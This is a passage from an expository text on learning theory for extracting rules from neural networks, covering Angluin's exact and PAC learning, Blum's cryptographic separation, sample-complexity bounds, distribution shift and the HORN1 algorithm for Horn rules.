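The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the target belongs to H, but only the proof that the learner halts uses this assumption. A bad hypothesis rarely passes the random tests even when the target lies outside H. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) applies this to a related automaton learner. The method can run on any language, regular or not, for which someone can answer membership queries, but it may never stop if no finite automaton recognizes the language.

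### Reused examples and interrupted runs

The proof above no longer applies if an analyst reuses one batch of labelled inputs for every test, because from the second test on, the hypothesis depends on the inputs used to test it. Reusing a batch does save labels, which matters when they are hard to obtain. *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages* describes a setup like this, in which every equivalence query is answered from a fixed corpus of labelled examples.

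Reusing the same test sentences can let a hypothesis pass with a large error. Suppose a learner keeps a list of "she" sentences, initially empty, and answers "he" for everything else. It adds each counterexample it receives to the list. If its equivalence queries are answered truthfully, it learns any function on the 360 sentences exactly after at most 360 corrections. But suppose the network always fills in "she" and the analyst tests every hypothesis on the same 74 distinct sentences. After 74 corrections, the list contains exactly those sentences and the hypothesis passes, although it is wrong on the other 286, an error of 79%. Its probability of passing on 74 fresh draws would have been about 10^−51.

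A fixed batch can still support a guarantee if it is large enough to cover every hypothesis the learner might choose, but its size then depends on ln |H| again. For the conjunctions, one batch of 544 examples would be enough for the whole run, fewer than Angluin's schedule uses in its first six tests. For automata with no limit on the number of states, |H| is infinite, so this argument gives no finite batch size. The learner can also check each new hypothesis against old examples first and run a fresh test only if it finds no disagreement. The proof still holds because the learner stops only when a hypothesis passes a fresh test.

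Stopping a test early makes it much more likely that an inaccurate hypothesis is accepted. If an analyst stops test 1 after 30 of its 74 draws and accepts the hypothesis when none of them shows a disagreement, a hypothesis with an error of 0.05 would be accepted about 21% of the time. The full test would accept it at most 2.5% of the time.

Analysts also limit the number of rounds in a run. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm* does this so that the learner returns an automaton even when the target is not regular. If the run reaches that limit, the automaton it returns has not passed a test, so the guarantee does not bound its error.

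A pass also needs careful interpretation when the hypothesis class may not fit the target. Suppose the analyst asks for ε = 0.01 but allows only trees with a single question, the best of which has an error of 0.025 on the pronoun sentences. Every hypothesis the learner can propose then has an error above ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of them ever passes, and the run continues until someone stops it. If one does pass, it is certain to violate the bound, however small δ is. The parameter δ limits the probability that the whole procedure ends by accepting a wrong hypothesis, not the share of accepted hypotheses that are wrong.

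## 1988–1994: classes that can be learned approximately but not exactly

Random tests turn any efficient exact learner into an efficient PAC learner, but the reverse conversion is not always possible. Angluin showed this in 1988 with a very simple class, in which each target equals 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others.

### Finding a single point

For example, a network might have 22 yes/no inputs and output 1 on exactly one of the 2^22 = 4,194,304 possible combinations. The learner knows this and has to find the combination. It may ask membership queries and equivalence queries, and each equivalence query may propose any single combination.

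Angluin's proof of the lower bound uses an adversary who answers these queries without having chosen a target. The adversary keeps a list of candidate points, starting with all of them.

1. If the learner asks for the target's value at x, the adversary answers 0 and crosses x off the list.
2. If the learner proposes x as the single point, the adversary rejects it, gives x itself as the counterexample and crosses x off.

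Each answer is true of every point still on the list, and each query removes at most one point. With n inputs, the learner may therefore need 2^n − 1 queries, which is 4,194,303 here. The adversary can delay choosing the target without cheating, because a truthful teacher who had picked the last remaining point at the start could have given the same answers.

A wrong proposal disagrees with the target at two points, the proposed point and the true one. The adversary never returns the true point as a counterexample, because that would end the search immediately.

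A PAC learner has a much easier task. It draws q inputs from D with their labels. If one of them has the label 1, the learner outputs that point, and otherwise it outputs any point that it has not drawn. Suppose it outputs y when the target is x. The error is then the probability of x plus the probability of y, and neither point appeared in the sample. Angluin chooses q so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every point with probability above ε/2 appears. Both x and y then have probability at most ε/2, and the error is at most ε. For this,

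q = (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + n ln 2)

examples are enough, which is 730 for n = 22 and ε = δ = 0.05. For n = 100 it is 2,893, while the exact learner may need about 10^30 queries. The sample need not even grow with n. Fewer than 2/ε points can have a probability above ε/2, so replacing n ln 2 with ln(2/ε) gives 268 examples for every n.

Under the uniform distribution, each input has probability 1/2^n, so a PAC learner would also be exact if ε were smaller than that. But its running time may grow with 1/ε, so it could take exponentially long.

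### How much depends on the rules of the game

In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) trace the single-point bound to two features of the model. The learner must propose hypotheses from the class, and the teacher may choose the least helpful counterexample.

Without the first restriction, the learner could propose "always 0". The only counterexample would be the target point, so the learner's second query would be correct. The same restriction affects the 3^n conjunctions that an analyst might use for the pronoun sentences. None of them is "always 0", and some of them pick out a single point, so Angluin's adversary can again force 4,194,303 queries. Adding "always 0" to the class reduces this to at most 24. The learner first proposes "always 0", receives as a counterexample an input on which the target is 1, and then proposes the conjunction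 of all 22 feature values in that input. Each later counterexample removes at least one condition.

The learner also does better with a less hostile teacher. If the teacher picks one of the two points of disagreement at random, each with probability 1/2, the learner finds the target after two wrong proposals on average. Braverman and colleagues extend this to every *symmetric* teacher, meaning one that would choose the same counterexample if the hypothesis and the target swapped places. For a finite class, the expected number of queries is then proportional to the class's Littlestone dimension. This is the depth of the largest complete binary tree of inputs in which every path of yes/no answers matches some hypothesis in the class, and it is 1 for single points.

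Random testing produces symmetric counterexamples, since it returns the first disagreement in a series of draws. Exact learning can still require many draws, because the result covers only the number of queries, not the number of draws needed to answer them. Under the uniform distribution, a hypothesis that picks the wrong single point disagrees with the target on two of 4,194,304 inputs, so a random test would need about two million draws on average to find a disagreement.

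### Blum's one-way sequence

The single-point bound disappears when the learner may propose "always 0". But Avrim Blum (1994), in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, proved that if one-way functions exist, exact learning is not always feasible, even with free choice of hypotheses. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, and much of cryptography assumes that they exist.

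Blum uses the *mistake-bound model*, in which an adversary presents inputs in any order and the learner predicts each label before seeing the true one. Every mistake is a counterexample to the learner's current hypothesis, so learning in this model is equivalent to learning from equivalence queries with unrestricted hypotheses.

The construction starts from a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches k random bits into 2k bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Everyone knows G, but the k-bit seed s is secret. The root of a binary tree holds s. Applying G to a node's value produces the values of its two children, with the left half of the output going to the left child and the right half to the right child. After k levels the tree has 2^k leaves, numbered from left to right.

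Each leaf has an input string and a label, which is the last bit of the leaf's value. The string contains the path to the leaf, written with 0 for left and 1 for right. Wherever the path turns left, the string also includes the value of the right child. The target is 1 on the strings of leaves with label 1, and 0 on all other strings.

Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) work through a toy case with k = 2 and the seed 10 in *PAC Learning to Sample*. Their G maps 10 to 01 and 11, 01 to 01 and 10, and 11 to 11 and 01.

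| Path to the leaf | Values recorded in the string | Value of the leaf | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 11 and 10 | 01 | 1 |
| 01 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 | 1 |
| 11 | none | 01 | 1 |

Someone who has the string for path 01 can read off the value of the root's right child, 11. Applying G to that value gives the two leaves below it, 11 and 01, and therefore their labels. In general, if leaf j lies to the right of leaf i, their paths split at a node where i's path goes left and j's goes right, and the string for i includes the value of that node's right child. Computing leaf j from that value takes at most k applications of G, even if 2^90 other leaves lie between i and j.

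Going left is hard because the string for path 10 records only the value of the last leaf, and finding the label for path 01 requires the root's left child. With k = 2 there are only four seeds to try, but with k in the hundreds there are too many.

### Why random examples are enough and an adversary's order is not

Blum's PAC learner draws (1/ε) ln(1/δ) labelled examples regardless of k, which is 60 for ε = δ = 0.05. Among the examples with label 1, it keeps the one whose leaf is furthest to the left. The hypothesis computes the correct string and label for leaves to the right of that leaf and predicts 0 for leaves to its left.

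The hypothesis can therefore be wrong only on strings with label 1 to the left of the one it kept. If we collect the strings with label 1 from left to right until their total probability reaches ε, the error can exceed ε only if the sample contains none of the collected strings. For m examples, the chance of that is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most δ for the sample size above.

The learner must be able to jump ahead. Under a uniform distribution, the sampled leaves are exponentially far apart, so a learner that moved one leaf at a time would need exponentially many steps to get from one example to another.

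An adversary defeats every efficient learner by presenting the strings from right to left. Each new string lets the learner compute everything to its right, which the learner has already seen. The next label looks random, so the learner is wrong about half the time.

To prove this, Blum supposes that some efficient learner makes at most P mistakes. That learner errs on at most a quarter of the first 4P strings, so at some position it predicts the label correctly with probability at least 3/4 over random seeds. Blum then replaces the recorded values with random bits, one level of the tree at a time. After the last replacement the label is unpredictable, so the learner's accuracy must drop noticeably at some level. This drop can be used to distinguish the output of G from random bits, which contradicts the assumption about G.

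Membership queries do not help. Nearly all inputs are labeled 0, so to learn anything from a query, the learner would have to produce a valid string it has not yet seen. Every such string lies further left and contains values the learner cannot compute.

The obstacle is entirely computational. The class has one target for each k-bit seed, so with unlimited time the majority-vote strategy needs at most k counterexamples. More generally, a learner with unlimited time can exactly learn any class over n yes/no features from polynomially many counterexamples if the class is PAC-learnable from polynomially many examples. The same strategy works because the logarithm of the size of such a class is polynomial in n.

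A separation of this kind has to rely on an unproved assumption. *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* (Tamon, 2014) describes a randomized learner that identifies any Boolean circuit exactly in polynomial time if it has a solver for NP problems. The learner uses the solver to pick candidates at random and takes a vote among a modest number of them. If P equalled NP, an efficient solver would exist and the learner could identify circuits exactly without outside help, so an unconditional proof of Blum's result would also prove P ≠ NP.

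Blum called the class "very non-natural" and noted that every natural class then known to have an efficient PAC learner also had an efficient exact learner, though the exact learner was sometimes harder and took longer to find. In 2021, Ozaki still described the known counterexamples as artificial. One of them, in *Learning Query Inseparable ELH Ontologies* (Ozaki, Persia and Mazzullo, 2019), needs no cryptographic assumption but depends on the form in which the learner must write its hypotheses. Blum's theorem is therefore weak evidence that exact learning will fail for ordinary rule classes.

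### When membership queries do not help

Someone extracting rules from a network can ask membership queries freely, and these make some classes much easier to learn. L* relies on them to learn finite automata. Kearns and Valiant had shown that without them, even predicting which strings an automaton accepts is as hard as breaking certain ciphers.

Angluin and Kharitonov (1991), in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, give evidence that CNF formulas are different. A CNF formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins features or negated features with "or", as in "(nurse or dancer) and (not Europe or born after 1970)". Assuming there are one-way functions that even polynomial-sized circuits cannot invert, they prove that either an efficient learner can predict CNF formulas from random examples alone, at least when the formula and the distribution are not too complex, or no efficient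 learner can predict them even with membership queries. The same holds for DNF formulas that allow negations.

The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. It extends a CNF formula φ over inputs x to a larger formula that is true only if φ is true on x and the input also contains a valid signature for x and each step of checking that signature. The larger formula can be written in CNF because a few clauses can verify each step. A membership query about a new x returns 0 unless the learner forges a signature.

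Suppose a learner could predict these larger formulas with membership queries. A second learner could then use it to predict φ without any queries. The second learner generates its own keys, signs each random example it receives and passes the signed example to the first. When the first learner queries an input it has already seen with a valid signature, the second returns the stored label. It answers 0 to every other query. These answers are wrong only if the first learner has forged a signature.

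The result does not cover extraction when the analyst chooses D and can generate inputs at will, because it relies on signed formulas, whose examples the learner cannot generate without the secret key. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether membership queries help with CNF formulas when the learner can generate the examples. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) proves that the way examples are generated can greatly affect how hard a class is to learn. In a setting where all algorithms share one random function, some classes are easy to learn whenever an efficient program generates the examples but take exponential time under some other distribution.

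For richer classes, Angluin and Kharitonov prove that even approximate learning with membership queries is infeasible under standard assumptions, such as that RSA encryption is hard to break. These classes include general Boolean formulas and threshold circuits of some constant depth, which resemble neural networks with a fixed number of layers and on/off units. In the proof, the target is a decryption function. A learner can make its own labelled examples by encrypting random bits, so predicting the label of a new example means breaking the cipher. No efficient method could reliably find good rules for such a network, although random tests would still expose bad ones.

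Membership queries are also less powerful when the learner may query only certain inputs. Under cryptographic assumptions, automata are no longer efficiently learnable when queries are restricted to some sets of strings. An analyst who queries a network only on well-formed sentences imposes this kind of restriction, though not necessarily a harmful one.

### What this means for extracting rules

If an exact learner runs for days without matching a network, rules with a small error may still be easy to find. The analyst can also require exactness on fewer inputs. Ozaki, Persia and Mazzullo studied ontologies, which are sets of general statements such as "every nephropathy is a renal disease". For the ontology language ELH, polynomially many queries are not enough if counterexamples may involve any collection of facts. If the collection is fixed in advance and the learner only has to be right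 about that collection, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for a broad class of these ontologies.

A rule with a small error bound can still be wrong on the input that matters most. If the network with 22 inputs outputs 1 on a single combination, the rule "always 0" has an error of about 0.00000024 under the uniform distribution. A first random test with ε = δ = 0.05 uses 74 draws and finds the exception about once in 57,000 runs. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 12.6 million random draws, three times the number of checks needed to test every input once.

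A hypothesis with a small error can still have many exceptions. In Blum's class with k = 100 and all leaves equally likely, 60 examples typically leave an error of around 1.6%, well within the 5% allowed, but the hypothesis is then wrong on about 2 · 10^28 strings.

An analyst who suspects errors in a particular group of inputs can choose a distribution D that samples that group more often. Otherwise, changing D only changes which inputs are likely to be missed, because every distribution over 4,194,304 inputs gives at least one of them a probability of at most 1 in 4,194,304.

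## From 1989: how many examples any guarantee needs

The sample sizes given so far, such as 74 draws for Angluin's first test and 544 for a batch that covers every conjunction, are enough for their guarantees. Whether fewer would also be enough depends on how the examples are used. Testing a hypothesis that is already fixed takes far fewer examples than choosing one from a large class.

### Certifying a fixed hypothesis

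Suppose an analyst compares a finished rule set with the network on m inputs drawn from D. If the error is ε, all m comparisons agree with probability (1 − ε)^m, and a larger error makes this less likely. To keep the chance of accepting a bad rule set down to δ, the analyst needs

m ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε).

For ε = δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 draws without a disagreement are enough. Angluin's formula uses the approximation (1/ε) ln(1/δ), which gives 60. Her first test takes 74 draws because it may use only half of δ.

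No test that draws inputs at random and always accepts a perfect match can use fewer draws. Suppose the rules match one network perfectly but disagree with a second on a set B of inputs whose total probability is just above ε. The test's outcome can differ between the two networks only if a draw lands in B. With probability close to (1 − ε)^m, none of the m draws does, and the test accepts the bad rules because the evidence is the same as for a perfect match. Few analysts would want a test that rejects half of all perfect matches at random, but such a test would need only 45 draws.

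A small domain needs slightly fewer examples. With 360 equally likely sentences, the smallest possible error above 0.05 is 19/360, so 56 draws are enough, or 52 if the analyst never draws the same sentence twice.

### Choosing a hypothesis with the same examples

Fifty-nine examples are too few for an analyst to safely choose a conjunction just because it fits them. There are 31 billion conjunctions over the 22 pronoun features, and one with an error of 0.05 fits 59 random examples with probability 0.048. If most of the conjunctions had roughly that error, about 1.5 billion of them would fit all the examples on average.

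The finite-class bound, which gave the 544 examples, makes the sample large enough to bring this average below δ:

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

If every rule set in H can be written in b bits, |H| is at most 2^b, and each extra bit adds (ln 2)/ε examples, about 14 at ε = 0.05. Short rules therefore need fewer examples for a guarantee, and they are also easier to read. If H instead contains all 2^360 functions on the pronoun sentences, the formula gives 5,051 examples, 14 times the number of sentences. That many examples is sufficient, but far more than necessary.

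Testing the chosen hypothesis on 59 fresh examples avoids the ln |H| term, but the hypothesis may fail the test. The larger sample guarantees in advance that, if H contains the target, any hypothesis that fits the sample will probably be good.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Counting hypotheses doesn't work for infinite classes, such as rules that output 1 when a number x is at most some threshold a. Bounds for these classes use the VC dimension d instead of ln |H|, where d is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1 because a single input can receive either label, but no threshold rule gives 0 to the smaller of two numbers and 1 to the larger.

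The VC dimension of conjunctions over n free yes/no features is at least n, because conjunctions can label the n inputs that each lack exactly one feature in every possible way. A conjunction of unnegated features rejects the input lacking feature i exactly when the conjunction includes feature i, so including the right features produces any given labelling. The VC dimension can't exceed log₂|H|, because labelling d inputs in every way takes 2^d hypotheses. For 22 features, it is between 22 and 34.

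Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, credits the classic upper bound to Vapnik (1982) and to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1989). It applies to any learner that outputs a hypothesis from H consistent with all its examples, and the number of examples it requires grows at most in proportion to

(1/ε)(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

The bound works because a class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most about (em/d)^d ways, where e is the base of the natural logarithm. When m is large, this is far fewer than the 2^m possible labellings, so the proof can count labellings instead of hypotheses.

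The constants in the VC bound are large. A version stated in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) implies that (4/ε)(2d ln(13/ε) + ln(2/δ)) examples are enough. For thresholds with ε = δ = 0.05, that is 1,185. A direct argument shows that 59 are enough. If the learner uses the largest example labelled 1 as its threshold, its error exceeds ε only if every draw misses the top ε of the probability below the true threshold. For conjunctions, even with d = 22, the VC formula gives about 19,900 examples, while counting gives 544. Counting is usually the better choice for a finite class.

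### The lower bound of 1989

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that every PAC learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) random examples if d ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time and may choose hypotheses from outside the class.

The proof uses a distribution in which the informative inputs are rare. It starts with d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One of them has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally.

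1. A sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples contains on average (d − 1)/4 draws of rare inputs. With probability above 7δ, it includes at most half of the rare inputs.
2. The labels of the missing rare inputs could be anything. If the target is chosen at random, the learner gets half of them wrong on average, which is at least a quarter of all the rare inputs. Its average error is therefore at least 8ε/4 = 2ε.
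3. The error on rare inputs can't exceed 8ε, so an average of 2ε means that it exceeds ε with probability above 1/7.
4. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a failure probability above δ. Since this holds on average over the targets, it holds for at least one of them.

Hanneke combines the VC lower bound with an older one, ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ), which is nearly the number of examples needed to certify one fixed hypothesis. For conjunctions over 22 features, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the older bound gives 88 examples and the VC bound, with d = 22, gives 14. The finite-class formula gives 576, so the number needed lies between 88 and 576.

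Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that for conjunctions the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. The same is true of k-DNF, which for k = 2 means any number of rules with at most two conditions each, all with output 1. But the constant can be large. With 22 features, the VC dimension of 2-DNF is at least 231, the number of pairs of features. The lower bound is 144 examples, while counting the formulas gives an upper bound of about 13,500. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, improved the constant in the lower bound by a factor of 8/3, but most of the gap remains.

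### Removing the logarithm

For general classes, the 1989 upper bound on the number of examples exceeded the lower bound by a factor of up to ln(1/ε). Ehrenfeucht and colleagues asked whether some learner could avoid the extra factor. Picking an arbitrary consistent hypothesis was not enough, because for some classes a learner that chooses badly needs the extra examples.

Hanneke settled the question by proving that a number of examples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε is always enough. The method, which builds on a 2015 result by Hans Simon, takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. Voting helps because two classifiers rarely make the same mistake. If the first errs on a sizeable region, an independent second sample contains many inputs from that region. The classifier trained on the second sample gets those inputs right, so it can err on only a small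 part of the region.

Later work simplified the vote. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved the same rate for bagging, a standard method that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines them by vote. In June 2026, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved that three classifiers, each trained on a separate third of the examples, are enough.

These results settle how the number of examples grows, but they don't let an analyst use a smaller sample. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy prove a bound of 10^7 · (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. For d = 22 and ε = δ = 0.05, that is five billion examples, about 1,200 times the number of distinct inputs. With the current constants, the bound improves on the older formula only when ε is below about e^(−1,250,000).

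Even a vote of three is a poor fit for rule extraction, since it usually falls outside H and a reader has to follow all three trees to predict one answer. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) notes that the bound with the logarithm is the best possible in general for learners that must output a member of H. Conjunctions avoid this logarithm because they can use the finite-class bound, which has no such term.

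All these rates assume realizability. Without it, 1/ε generally becomes 1/ε². *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) proves a rate of nearly 1/ε for some classes when the labels are deterministic, as a network's are. Its learner memorizes examples, so it doesn't output a short rule set either.

### What freely chosen queries can save

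Someone with access to a network can choose inputs as well as draw them at random. In the construction by Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, a learner that knows which inputs are rare can ask for their d − 1 labels directly. It then needs far fewer labels than with random draws, and the number no longer depends on ε. It still has to query at least three quarters of the rare inputs to keep its average error within ε, because it guesses half of the remaining labels wrong on average. Turán (1993) studied such limits in *Lower Bounds for PAC Learning with Queries*.

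The (1/ε) ln(1/δ) term is harder to avoid. Eisenberg and Rivest (1990), in *On the Sample Complexity of PAC-Learning Using Random and Chosen Examples*, proved that the number of random examples must still grow at least in proportion to this term, however the learner chooses its queries. Their theorem applies when the learner does not know D and the class is *dense in itself*, which means that for every hypothesis and every way of assigning finite weight to the inputs, there are other hypotheses that differ from it only on sets of arbitrarily small weight. Thresholds, half-spaces and rectangles in the plane are examples of such classes.

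Eisenberg's 1992 thesis of the same title gives the argument, which starts by running the learner on some target. Because the class is dense in itself, it contains a second target that differs from the first only on inputs the learner almost never examines. The argument then picks an input w on which the two targets disagree and moves probability ε onto it. Unless the learner draws w, it almost always receives the same data for both targets, but its answer on w can be right for only one of them. Membership queries don't help because the learner can't tell which input is w.

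No class on a finite set of inputs is dense in itself, since two different hypotheses must differ on at least one input and every input could have weight 1. A learner could also query every input and need no random examples. Much the same argument still applies when there are too many inputs to query. Suppose a network has 100 yes/no inputs, and H contains "always 0" and every rule that outputs 1 on a single input. If the learner sees only zeros, then even after a billion queries there is some input w that it has almost certainly neither seen nor proposed as the exception. Suppose the true rule outputs 1 only on w, and w has probability just above 0.05. The learner then fails whenever its random draws miss w, so at δ = 0.05 it needs 59 draws, the same number needed to certify a fixed hypothesis.

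An analyst who generates the test inputs does know D, and queries can then reduce the number of examples needed by much more. If D is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the target is a threshold rule, binary search halves the uncertain interval with each query and is certain to reach an error below 0.001 after ten. By Eisenberg's lower bound, a learner with only random examples needs more than (1/(4ε)) ln(1/δ) of them, or about 749 at ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. The thesis extends the search to half-spaces of an n-dimensional simplex, the generalization of a triangle, using at most n²(log₂(s/ε) + 4) queries, where s is a known limit on how densely D can concentrate its probability.

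Even when D is known, each answer provides only one bit. A learner therefore needs about log₂ M queries if the class contains M hypotheses that all differ from one another by more than 2ε. *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (2026) uses this argument to derive a lower bound proportional to n log(1/ε) for half-spaces through the origin with normally distributed inputs.

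Binary search is certain to work only because of realizability, the assumption that the network is itself a threshold function. Suppose the network outputs 1 up to 0.3, but also between 0.6 and 0.9. The search first queries 0.5, gets a 0 and never queries above 0.5 again. It settles on a threshold near 0.3, with an error of about 0.3. A certifying test of 59 random draws would miss this mistake less than once in a billion runs. Any fixed list of test inputs can miss errors in the same way as the search. It therefore makes sense to find a hypothesis with queries and certify it with random draws, as Angluin's conversion does.

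### The cost of pushing ε towards zero

A network with 20 yes/no features has 1,048,576 possible inputs. The table shows how many draws from a uniform D it takes to certify one fixed hypothesis at δ = 0.05.

| ε | Draws without a disagreement | Exceptions the guarantee still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 52,428 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 10,485 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 1,048 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 104 |
| just under 1/1,048,576 | about 3.14 million | 0 |

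As in the earlier example with 22 features, ruling out a single exception by sampling takes three times as many comparisons as a full check. This is because random draws repeat inputs, so after 3.14 million draws, about 5% of the inputs have not come up. Drawing without repeats would take 996,148 comparisons, 95% of the full check, so accepting a 5% risk saves only 5% of the work. In general, ruling out k or more exceptions among N equally likely inputs takes about 3N/k draws with repetition. Sampling therefore takes fewer comparisons than a full check only if the analyst can tolerate a few exceptions.

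Exact identification takes far fewer examples if the hypotheses in H are far apart. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) describes the general principle that if any two hypotheses differ with probability at least η under D, a PAC learner that gets its error below η has found the target exactly. For example, there are 9,921 conjunctions of at most three of the 20 features, and under the uniform distribution any two differ on at least an eighth of the inputs. By the counting argument, 92 random examples are enough to identify the target exactly with 95% probability. This works only if the network computes such a conjunction. If the network differs from one on a single input, the 92 examples will almost certainly not include that input.

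### When the inputs in use come from another distribution

A guarantee under D also limits the error under another distribution Q if Q never favours an input too strongly. Suppose every input is at most R times as likely in use as in testing, so that Q(x) ≤ R · D(x) for all x. Adding up both sides over the inputs on which rules and network disagree gives

error under Q ≤ R · error under D ≤ Rε.

For example, the error of the nurse hypothesis rises from 0.025 to 0.5 when half of the sentences in use concern dancers born after 1970. If the nine possible sentences about them are equally common, each has probability 1/18 instead of 1/360, so R = 20 and the error equals the bound, 20 · 0.025 = 0.5. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 after such a shift, the analyst would have to test at ε = 0.0025, which takes 1,197 draws instead of 59.

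If the analyst considers several distributions plausible, testing on an equal mixture of them keeps R small. With three distributions, each input is at most three times as likely under any of them as under the mixture, so a single test of 179 draws at ε = 0.05/3 covers all three.

A cap on every input is a strict condition. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) limits an average of the changes instead, so a few inputs may become much more common. For such shifts, the worst possible error in use depends only on the error under D, whatever the rules look like. For example, suppose the squared deviation of Q(x)/D(x) from 1 averages at most 1 over D. An error of p under D can then grow to p + √(p(1 − p)), which turns 0.05 into about 0.27. Keeping the error in use below 0.05 requires an error of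 about 0.0023 in testing, or some 1,300 draws. For a fixed allowance of this kind, the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε as ε shrinks, even when H contains the target.

None of these bounds covers inputs that D never produces. If the analyst samples only sentences about people born before 1970, sentences about people born later have probability zero in testing, so no finite R exists for a use that includes them. The rules could match the network on every sentence the analyst might have drawn and still be wrong about everyone born later.

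## 1992: learning if-then rules by asking questions

Random tests can show that a set of rules is good enough, but the analyst first needs rules to test. *Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses* (Angluin, Frazier and Pitt, 1992) gave an algorithm for Horn rules, HORN1, that finds rules that exactly match the target using polynomially many membership and equivalence queries. Blum and colleagues later adapted it to extract their rules about nurses from BERT models.

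A Horn formula is a set of Horn rules. An input violates a rule if it has all of the rule's conditions but lacks the conclusion (every input lacks ⊥). The formula accepts an input, giving it the value 1, if the input violates none of the rules.

### Why intersections help

A Horn formula that accepts two inputs also accepts their intersection, the input with exactly the features they share. If the intersection violated a rule, it would have all the rule's conditions but lack its conclusion. Both inputs would then have the conditions, and at least one would lack the conclusion, so that input would violate the rule too. Conversely, every Boolean function whose accepted inputs are closed under intersection can be written as a Horn formula, a result that Arias and Balcázar (2011), in *Construction and learnability of canonical Horn formulas*, credit to Horn and McKinsey.

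HORN1 relies on a similar property. If x violates a rule and s has all the conditions of that rule, then the intersection x ∩ s also violates the rule. The intersection keeps the conditions because both inputs have them, and it lacks the conclusion because x does. Intersecting can therefore remove irrelevant features from an example while preserving the violation.

Irrelevant features are the main difficulty, because a rejected input violates some rule but the learner can't tell which one. Angluin and colleagues describe two simpler methods that fail for this reason. One turns each rejected input into a rule with all the input's features as conditions. Suppose the target is the single rule a → ⊥ and there are 20 other features. The teacher can return an input with a and ten of the others, and the new rule excludes only inputs with all eleven features. The teacher can repeat this for each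 of the 184,756 possible sets of ten.

The other method drops features one at a time as long as the target still rejects the input, much as Valiant's algorithm does for monotone DNF. Suppose the target rules are b ∧ c → d and b → a, and the counterexample has the features a, b and c. Dropping a and then c leaves only b, which the target rejects because of b → a. The learner adds that rule, but the rule does not exclude the original counterexample, so the teacher can keep returning the same input and the learner will keep shrinking it to b.

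### The loop

HORN1 uses new counterexamples to shrink old ones. It keeps an ordered list of inputs that the target rejects. For each stored input s, the hypothesis contains a rule whose conditions are the features of s. A rule may have several conclusions, which is shorthand for several Horn rules with the same conditions. The list starts empty, so the first hypothesis accepts everything. The learner then repeats these steps:

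1. Ask an equivalence query. If the answer is yes, stop. Otherwise, let x be the counterexample.
2. If the target accepts x, the hypothesis is too strict. In every rule that x violates, delete the conclusions that x lacks. If the conclusion is ⊥, replace it with all the features of x that are not already conditions of the rule.
3. If the target rejects x, compare x with each stored input s in order. Wherever x ∩ s is smaller than s, ask a membership query about x ∩ s. Find the first s for which the target rejects x ∩ s, and put x ∩ s in its place. The features that s loses move from the conditions of its rule to the conclusions, unless the conclusion is ⊥, which stays. If there is no such s, add x to the end of the list with the rule x → ⊥.

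A new rule starts with ⊥ because that is the strongest possible conclusion. The algorithm then weakens the conclusion as far as necessary to fit inputs that the target accepts.

### A run by hand

Suppose the target has four features and two rules, a ∧ b → c and a ∧ c → d. Angluin and colleagues use the same target to illustrate an earlier version of their algorithm. We write "abd" for the input with a, b and d but not c, and "ab → cd" for a ∧ b → c ∧ d. The target rejects four of the 16 inputs, because ab and abd violate ab → c, and ac and abc violate ac → d. The teacher could have chosen counterexamples in many other ways.

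| Equivalence query | Counterexample and target's value | Membership query and answer | Stored inputs | Next hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accept everything) | abc: 0 | none | abc | abc → ⊥ |
| 2 | abcd: 1 | none | abc | abc → d |
| 3 | abd: 0 | ab: 0 | ab | ab → cd |
| 4 | ac: 0 | a: 1 | ab, ac | ab → cd, ac → ⊥ |
| 5 | abcd: 1 | none | ab, ac | ab → cd, ac → bd |
| 6 | acd: 1 | none | ab, ac | ab → cd, ac → d |
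| 7 | none, the answer is yes | none | ab, ac | |

After query 3, the stored input abc shrinks to ab. The old input violated ac → d, but the new one violates ab → c instead, so the learner has no evidence for ac → d until it receives the counterexample ac. A membership query then shows that the target accepts a, the intersection of ac and ab, so the learner adds ac to the list as a separate entry instead of merging the two.

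The final hypothesis contains ab → d, which follows from the target's rules but is not one of them. Arias and Balcázar proved that HORN1 ends with the same set of rules for a given target, whichever counterexamples it receives. No equivalent set has fewer rules, if rules with the same conditions count as one.

### Why the list stays short

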